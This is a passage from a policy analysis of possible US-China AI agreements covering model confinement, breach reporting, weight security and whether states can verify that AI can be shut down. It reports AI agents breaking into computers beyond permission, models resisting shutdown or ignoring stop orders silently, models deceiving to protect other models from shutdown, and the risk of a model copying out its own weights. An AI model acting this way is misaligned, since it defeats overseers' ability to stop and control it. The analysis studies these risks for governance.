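Chinese policy supports open release but is also moving towards controlling it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Earlier in July, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

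On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It would restrict exports of the core technology, including weights, of certain models trained on "important data" (data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety). A model would qualify if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) or ranked among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. The draft thus distinguishes using a model from possessing its weights, as the first kind of confinement does.

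The draft would not amount to a promise of confinement, however, because it exempts technology already in the public domain and offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Companies must currently register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

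China's Commerce Ministry justified the draft partly by citing the risk that non-state actors might misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure. That is more specific than anything China has said in its published accounts of the talks with the United States. Companies are also becoming more cautious. Alibaba, for example, released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

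The leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their most capable models closed. Anthropic also offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. But other American companies support open models. Hugging Face promotes them, and the chip company Nvidia is working with developers to make them more widely available. For Washington, open weights are also an obstacle to Bessent's proposal to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors.

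Confining a closed model gains time only until an open model can do the same things. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the abilities its agents had shown at Hugging Face. It gave no date, and because it was explaining its own accident, it had some reason to say that others would soon face the same problem. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American leaders over the summer. If open models were, say, eight months behind, a treaty that took a year to negotiate would come too late to confine the abilities that had prompted it, though it could still cover the next generation.

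### Three draft clauses

The two governments could keep a list of the models an agreement covers and revise it twice a year. For these "listed models", the three meanings of confinement might become the following clauses:

- **Weights:** Each party shall ensure that the weights of every listed model remain at facilities it has declared to the other party.
- **Running copies:** Each party shall ensure that every copy of a listed model runs only on chips it has declared to the other party.
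- **Actions:** Each party shall prevent AI agents operated by companies or research bodies in its jurisdiction from entering a computer in the other party's territory without the permission of that computer's owner.

| Test | Weights | Running copies | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | At declared sites only | Large deployments yes, single copies hardly | Yes, if the victim notices |
| Threshold or clear answer | Yes, once the parties define altered versions | Yes | Yes, apart from failed attempts |
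| Attributable | Yes, to the state that listed the model | Difficult if the chips are in a third country | Yes, if investigators can identify the operator |
| Survives technical change | Yes, while the list is up to date | Less well as copies need fewer chips | Yes |
| Checkable without exposing secrets | Partly | Partly | Mostly |

Inspectors could check part of the weights clause without reading the weights. The developer would register a fingerprint, a short number computed from the file, and the inspectors would compute it again on site. A match would show that one copy is where it should be, but it would not rule out a second copy elsewhere. Baker and colleagues list locating models and data that someone may be disguising as an unsolved research challenge. Rounding the weights slightly also changes the fingerprint, although the model may behave almost the same, so the clause would have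 to cover altered versions. The list of declared facilities would also be useful to thieves.

The running-copies clause is hard to check because a single copy needs far fewer chips than the large projects that Baker and colleagues consider. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte, so ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. Inspectors might notice a secret commercial service with millions of users but would probably miss one copy on a rented rack, whether a person or the model itself put it there.

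A country that publishes a listed model's weights would breach the weights clause immediately, and the running-copies clause as soon as anyone ran a downloaded copy. China could therefore accept these two clauses only if its companies stopped publishing their best models, or if the list left those models out. China's draft export rules suggest choosing models for the list with a threshold based on the world's top ten, which would not go out of date as a fixed amount of computation does. The governments would still need a ranking that both accepted, and a developer could try to avoid the rule by holding back its best results.

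The actions clause is the clearest of the three because it concerns an event on somebody else's computer. It also covers what happened in 2026. It applies only to companies and research bodies because, according to the payoff tables, neither government is likely to give up hacking by its own agencies. With those agencies exempt, a government whose spies were caught could blame a company's test, and a company's real accident could look like espionage.

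To settle such a dispute, investigators would have to examine the agent's records. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two of them were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct an incident without publishing everything they saw. But OpenAI had agreed to let in American researchers, and getting a company to accept investigators whom Beijing trusted would be much harder.

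### Would a duty to report breaches be enough?

The two governments could instead promise only to report breaches, as in the middle step of the incident scale. Each would notify the other within 24 hours of learning of an unauthorised entry. No inspector would have to visit a data centre, and companies could keep publishing weights, though nobody could expect a developer to report what strangers do with them.

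The weakness of the 24-hour rule is that the 24 hours start only when the company learns of the breach. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email. OpenAI had recorded the breach by day 54, so the rule would have brought the warning forward by about 28 days at most and would not have shortened the first 54. In Anthropic's case, nobody noticed the earliest break-in for about three months, and the company then took three days to notify the victims. Slow detection accounted for most of the delay in both cases.

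The parties would also have to define when a company knows about an intrusion. If one engineer's observation in late May counted, OpenAI's deadline would have passed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by not telling them. The clearest trigger would be the first time anyone on the staff recorded an intrusion in writing.

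A duty that applies only once a company knows of a breach also gives companies a reason not to look for one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back through old records, and Anthropic found all three of its own breaches the same way. An agreement should therefore require developers to keep their agents' records and search them at fixed intervals. Governments could tell each other how many runs their companies had searched, without handing over the records.

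Without such searches, a rival's silence is weak evidence that no break-in occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a company's agents break into a foreign system in a given quarter. If the company detects half of such break-ins, a quarter without a report lowers the probability only to about 11%. If it detects 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. The value of a reporting duty therefore depends on how well companies monitor their own agents.

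A warning must also reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for public tip-offs. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Officials also had their own reasons to keep quiet. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". The planned US-China incident channel could shorten such delays if both ends had staff on duty.

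Australia may provide the first test of a domestic reporting duty. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. The review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The threat of prosecution might lead companies to watch their agents more closely, but also to be slower to admit what they find.

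## Do rival states want each other's model weights to be secure?

Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists or criminals to steal the other's model weights. But each may want its own spies to reach them, to copy the model, learn how far the rival has come or damage the project. Perfect security would also keep out those spies, so each government has mixed feelings about asking the other to secure its weights.

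### What stolen weights give the thief

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are worth more to a thief than a developer's other secrets. They contain the result of everything the developer spent on data, computation and research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough chips to run the model. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights and may even be possible to infer from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The thief can also ignore the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

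Stealing a model's weights saves the cost of training the model but not the cost of running it. A country short of chips has more to gain from skipping the training run, so American export controls on chips have the side effect of making American weights a more attractive target.

A state may also want to tamper with a rival's model or stop the rival from using it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect states to have the strongest incentives to acquire a company's models, or to keep a rival from having them, when the company is close to automating AI research itself.

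### Why the trailing state gains most from weak security

In an invented example, a leading state gains 1 point if its spies can copy the trailing state's weights. The trailing state gains 3 points from copying the leader's, because the stolen model is better than its own. Each state loses 4 points if a terrorist group causes a catastrophe with stolen weights. If anyone can steal the rival's weights, the chance of such a catastrophe is 50%.

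| Who can steal the rival's weights | Score for the leading state | Score for the trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| States only | 1 | 3 |
| Anyone | −1 | 1 |

Each state would most like its own spies, but not terrorists, to have access to the rival's weights. If that isn't possible, the leading state prefers the rival's weights to be fully secure, while the trailing state prefers them to be open to anyone. The trailing state's preference would change only if the chance of a catastrophe rose above 75%. The threshold for the leading state is 25%.

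Each state also loses when the other steals from it. If the victim loses as much as the thief gains, mutual spying leaves the leader 2 points worse off and the trailing state 2 points better off. An agreement that ended all theft would reverse this, so the trailing state would probably want something in return for signing.

The United States currently has less to steal from China than the scores suggest, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If Beijing's draft export rules led companies to keep more models closed, American spies would have more reason to try to steal their weights.

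State theft also creates a second copy of the model that is only as secure as the thief's storage, a risk that both sides may overlook. RAND counts several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A leading state that suspected a theft would have good reason to hope that the thief guarded the copy well.

### How distillation differs from theft

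In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models, but it is contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms of use forbid it.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a typical project. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team could then reuse the examples without querying o1 again.

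| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | A complete working copy | Examples that teach selected skills |
| What the taker still needs | The architecture and chips to run the model | A model of its own, and chips to train and run it |
| What it leaves behind | Monitoring and filters on the developer's servers | Most of the teacher's other abilities, and possibly its safeguards |
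| What can stop it | Secure storage, networks and staff | Account checks, usage limits and altered answers |

Distillation data can be very cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that producing a billion tokens of answers would take less than $5,000 of computing, though customers pay more than that and newer models may cost more to run. But distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

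Distillation does not require taking a model's weights, so even perfect weight security would not prevent it. If a Chinese developer distils dangerous skills from a closed American model and then publishes its own weights, a terrorist group can download them without stealing anything. Anthropic has warned that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*.

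### The American accusations and China's answer

In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy the performance of OpenAI's models through distillation. Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

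*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, gives more detail. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns.

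China rejected the accusations the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson also accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

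Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. An American official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitment.

The public evidence supports some of the American claims better than others. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. Published papers also cannot establish that companies used disguised accounts. The evidence for that would be in the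 American developers' account and traffic records.

The advisory also gives dates that conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give is still too early. The campaigns may still have happened, but the conflicting dates are a reason to want the underlying records before relying on the advisory's details.

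Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

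A treaty rule on distillation would be hard to enforce, and the dispute is hard to settle, because only the teacher model's developer sees the requests and intermediaries hide who sent them. To prove its case, the developer would have to show a rival state how it detects suspicious accounts, which would help the next distillation campaign evade it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending soldiers. It then defined five security levels by which attackers each should stop.

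| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example of its measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, disloyal staff | Interfaces that make copying the weights difficult | Two |
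| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Eight |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

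One measure at the higher levels limits how much data can leave the storage area. If the only cable out can carry 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to send out a two-trillion-parameter model of 2,000 gigabytes. At six bytes a word, the same cable could carry roughly 170 million words of written answers a day, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and badly hamper legitimate work.

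### What developers have adopted since 2024

Several developers now decide how much security a model needs based on its capabilities. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels for specific dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, these were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company.

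Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers' security levels are not public and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. This would fall short of even SL2.

The most ambitious plan since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, and the acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

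The draft would cut the whole network off from the outside world and keep each store of weights in a single building. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In March 2026 the draft still listed security gaps in the chips. For example, part of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor in the same computer, and commercial chips were not designed to resist physical attack.

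A developer could reach SL5 and still lose its lead, because its methods are much harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, some of which is simple enough to convey in a brief conversation. A spy who learns a better training method may be able to help build a model like the rival's, though that would take longer than running stolen weights.

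### Could a promise stop terrorists but not spies?

The gap between SL3 and SL4 suggests a compromise. Each government could promise to protect listed models against non-state thieves, as SL3 is meant to do, and say nothing about the other's intelligence services. This would match the middle row of the table above, the level of security each state most wants for its rival's weights. It would also be easier to sign than a ban on spying, which neither state would trust the other to keep.

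SL3 would still make espionage somewhat harder for states. RAND rated eight of its 38 attack methods as probably feasible for states but not for lesser attackers. Most of the other 30 are open to both, so a company that blocks them hinders states too. A state whose agencies can use the remaining eight would lose little.

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a treaty that called only for "SL3" would leave the two sides to argue over what it requires. The treaty could instead list a few measures that are clearly either in place or not, such as keeping weights off personal devices, having at least two independent layers of protection and paying outsiders to attempt a break-in every year. The list would need regular revision, since criminals using capable AI agents may soon be able to carry out attacks that only states can today.

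The strongest argument against stopping at SL3 is that an AI model might escape. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, might try to copy its own weights out. They expect the defences against this to overlap substantially with those against states. If so, a security gap that both governments leave for their spies could also let a model with state-level hacking skills escape. Two governments that take loss of control seriously may eventually have to choose between confining their own models and being able to steal each other's.

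### Does vulnerability to sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists think very strong security is itself dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. If one state tried, its rivals could disable the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

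Stronger security can make a state more willing to bid for dominance, because rivals are less able to stop it. Suppose the state gives up 4 points to make the bid and gains 10 if it succeeds. If rivals have a 70% chance of stopping the bid, the expected result is 0.3 × 10 − 4, or −1, and the state does better not to try. If stronger security cuts that chance to 40%, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 4, or 2, and the state does better to try. A rival that saw the security improving might conclude that it had to strike soon or lose the chance.

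Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that such a balance would need security strong enough to keep weights from non-state actors, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. That is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms. The SL5 Task Force wants to remove this vulnerability when a company is close to automating AI research, which is about when it matters most according to the theory.

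Barnett and Scher doubt that the balance would be stable, and they rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of misuse as low. They think rivals can probably see and sabotage frontier projects today, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A state that cannot tell how advanced a project is may attack too early or too late. Barnett and Scher favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, so they are not neutral, but their point about visibility doesn't depend on that preference.

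*Demonstrating Restraint* criticises Hendrycks and a later co-author for asserting that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could deliberately earn that trust. It also notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, and places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

Strong security for model weights would leave rival states with fewer ways to sabotage a data centre covertly, though they could still cut its power or hit it with a missile. A state that could once have corrupted a training run in secret might have to choose between bombing the building and doing nothing. Strong security could therefore make sabotage rarer but much more dangerous when it happened.

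### How help and inspection can serve spying

If the two governments agreed on SL3 and wanted to confirm that it was met, an inspector would need to know where the weights are, who can reach them and what defences protect them. A thief would want the same information. A report on an attempted break-in would be even more useful to a thief, because it would list the weaknesses found.

Making a facility more secure reduces what its owner can let foreign inspectors see. RAND's list of routes for human spies includes access that the organisation has approved. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device, so a visitor would not need much equipment. At SL5, RAND would have everyone supervised, and the task force's draft lets only people with the highest clearance enter the most sensitive areas unescorted.

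Donated security equipment carries a similar risk, because a state that supplied locks, cameras or encryption devices could hide a way past them. Bucknall and colleagues give much the same warning about jointly built verification tools. Published advice is safer, because the recipient can study it and buy its own equipment. RAND's levels and the task force's draft are public, so Chinese developers can already use them without asking Washington.

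The Open Skies Treaty suggests a way to make inspections less dangerous. Under the treaty, the observed country could supply the aircraft, as Bucknall and colleagues note. A state could likewise supply the device that limits data leaving its weight store, let the other side examine an identical one at a neutral laboratory, and have an escorted inspector check the seal on the installed device. The inspector would learn that the limit exists without seeing the network behind it. This would confirm only one security measure at one site, and the two sides would need a way to check that the devices were identical.

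Weight security isn't on the agenda yet. When Bessent described the new dialogue in November, China's foreign ministry was rejecting American suspicions of spying involving the chipmaker Nvidia as "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either side would find it hard to propose visits to the other's most sensitive buildings at such a moment.

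### American help with Soviet nuclear material

The United States once helped to secure a former rival's nuclear weapons and materials. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its successor states had thousands of nuclear weapons and large stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, but little money to guard them. Congress created an assistance programme that year, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it.

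American and Soviet scientists had already worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After 1991 the United States paid for secure containers, safer railway wagons, fences, cameras, radiation detectors at exits and systems for tracking nuclear material. It also helped build a large storage site at Mayak in the Urals.

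American visitors did not learn warhead designs, and Russia restricted or refused access to its most sensitive sites, including plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. This caused long arguments, because the United States wanted to know whether Russia was using the equipment that American money had bought. The two sides still improved security at many places, partly because the United States could pay for a fence around a building without seeing what was inside.

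The precedent supports an agreement aimed at stopping non-state thieves. Washington and Moscow kept spying on each other throughout, and each could want plutonium kept from terrorists without trusting the other's intentions. The precedent also shows that help can be useful even when the helper cannot confirm everything.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. The United States had plenty of plutonium and little reason to steal Russia's, whereas a stolen frontier model could close a gap of months or years. Russia accepted visitors partly because it needed the money, but China's AI companies do not need American money for security. Guards can detect missing plutonium by weighing its container, while copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. Work on a data centre's security may also reveal how its owner trains models, whereas a fence around a warhead store does not improve the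 warheads.

Relations between the two governments also limited how long the help lasted. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security at its own sites in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. The fences and detectors stayed in place, but the Americans lost most of their chances to check whether anyone was maintaining them.

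## Can one state confirm that another can shut its AI down?

A state may be able to shut its AI down because the model complies with a stop order, or because people can cut off the hardware whatever the model does. A foreign government would need different evidence for each. Compliance is a behaviour that varies with the model, the task and the wording of the order. A cut-off depends on switches, cables and people with the authority to use them, and outsiders can watch it work.

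### Do models stop when someone tells them to?

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how researchers gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model was notified that requesting the next problem would run a script to switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

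An added instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to shut down even if that interrupted its task, it resisted in 67% of runs. When they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% with similarly strict wording. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the prompts. If so, a small change in how a model receives an instruction can determine whether it obeys.

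In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance on a physical robot as well. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

Critics think the models were trying to finish their work, not to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's setting, and attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when they were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more. He also objects that the experiment used a single task with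 no serious harm at stake, and that after the instructions were reworded, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

An agent's motive for ignoring a stop order matters less to a rival government than to an engineer, because the agent is still running even if it was only trying to finish a task. The critics' explanation is encouraging mainly because it suggests clear instructions as a remedy, but that remedy works only while the developer controls what the agent reads.

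### Tests on 2026 models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models. They inserted a stop request at various points in recordings of agents doing software work and observed what each model did next. The six versions of the request ranged from a plain stop order to a notice of an emergency elsewhere in the company. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

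The team also ran trials without the signature check. In a further set it planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. Stopping was the mistake there, because anyone could have written the text. These are the results for one set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
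|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator's orders to stop, but it usually stopped for strangers too. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for a stranger, but it ignored nearly half of its operator's orders when it had no way to check them. A signature check makes it easier for most of the models to obey their operator while refusing strangers. The three Chinese models had the highest failure rates when the check was available, but this is weak evidence of a national difference because one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, is far smaller than a frontier model.

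In trials based on real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature on the shutdown order. Kimi K3 postponed one scheduled shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. On the other two sets of tasks, most models that failed to stop issued their next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

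A developer might use one AI system to supervise and stop another. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from two University of California campuses in which seven models received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, and their methods included deception and disabling the shutdown. Developers may therefore need people to oversee an AI supervisor.

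### Why is a passed test weak evidence abroad?

Four of the seven models never failed in about 3,000 trials each on the developers' conversations. Even if those trials were independent, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100 agents in every 100,000. The trials drew on only 50 conversations, so the real uncertainty is larger. Failure rates on one kind of work also poorly predict those on another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9% of trials on one set of programming tasks and in 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

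Biyani and colleagues concede that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would score as fully compliant. They tested models only with goals given in the prompt, and a model that had acquired its own goal during training might resist more. A model also passed if it replied that it would stop, although this does not show that the program has ended.

A foreign government has further reasons for doubt. Its rival chooses which model to present and can change the model's instructions the next day, and both sets of experiments show how much instructions matter. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When judge models rated the trials built from real conversations, they found them about as likely to be tests as genuine use, which suggests that realistic tests are possible. But new tests need fresh records of real work, which a company is unlikely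 to give to a rival state.

### What has to be cut off, and who can do it?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program keeps running, and commands already sent may still take effect. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need, and no halt can take back a message or payment the agent has already sent.

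What a foreign witness could learn depends on where the system runs:

| What is running | Who can stop it | What a foreign witness could check |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer or the data centre's operator | Whether the chips' power use falls |
| The developer's own copies | The developer or the data centre's operator | Whether power use falls and the service stops answering |
| Copies on a rented cloud at home | The cloud company, and usually the developer | Whether the cloud company carries out the order |
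| Copies on a foreign cloud | The cloud company, under another country's laws | Little, unless that country agrees |
| Published or stolen copies | Whoever runs them | Almost nothing |

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to act. Nobody planned this as a demonstration, but it is fairly good evidence that a large developer can quickly end public access to a model. It doesn't show that every copy stopped, since a company can keep running a model internally after its customers have lost access.

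The order relied on export controls because no American law gave officials the power to halt a running AI system. Perez finds that a lack of authority is common. He used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible in principle but something it required was missing, and in 506 of the 632 that was legal authority. For autonomous agents, it was usually the technology that was missing (30 of 35 cases). Perez warns that the classification by autonomy is among the least reliable. Still, the results suggest that a government should ask its rival both who may order an agent to stop and whether the order would work.

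### What does the law count as a shutdown?

California nearly adopted a legal definition of AI shutdown in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed that September, would have required developers of certain large models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as the "cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model itself and all derivatives "controlled by" the developer. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to carry out a shutdown. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

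The definition is a useful starting point for a treaty because it covers training as well as finished models. "Promptly" would need to be replaced with a specific time limit. "Controlled by" leaves a more serious gap, because a developer does not control copies that others have stolen or downloaded. The developer could carry out a full shutdown as the bill defined it while thousands of those copies kept running.

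The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large providers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would then check this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill had not become law by early October.

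The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others, but one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. An agreement between states would need to cover internal and test systems explicitly, since these have caused the most serious incidents so far.

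The rules already on the books are narrower:

| | Main provisions | What they can stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require reports of critical safety incidents | Nothing | Nobody |
| European Union | The AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, and lets the European Commission require a general-purpose model's withdrawal | A high-risk system in use; a model's availability on the market | The business using the system; the Commission |
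| China | Measures of 2023 on generative AI and of 2026 on human-like AI services | A service that breaks the rules or poses a major security threat | The provider, then regulators |

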